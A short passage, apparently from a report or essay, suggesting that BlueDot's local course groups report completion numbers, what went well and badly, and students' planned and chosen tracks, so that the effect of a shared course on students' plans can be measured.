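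Local groups could add to the evidence because they run the same curricula in different orders and with different kinds of students. Landes asks them to report how many people finished, what went well and badly, and who stood out. If they also reported which track students planned to follow at the start and which they chose at the end, BlueDot would begin to learn whether a shared course changes students' plans.
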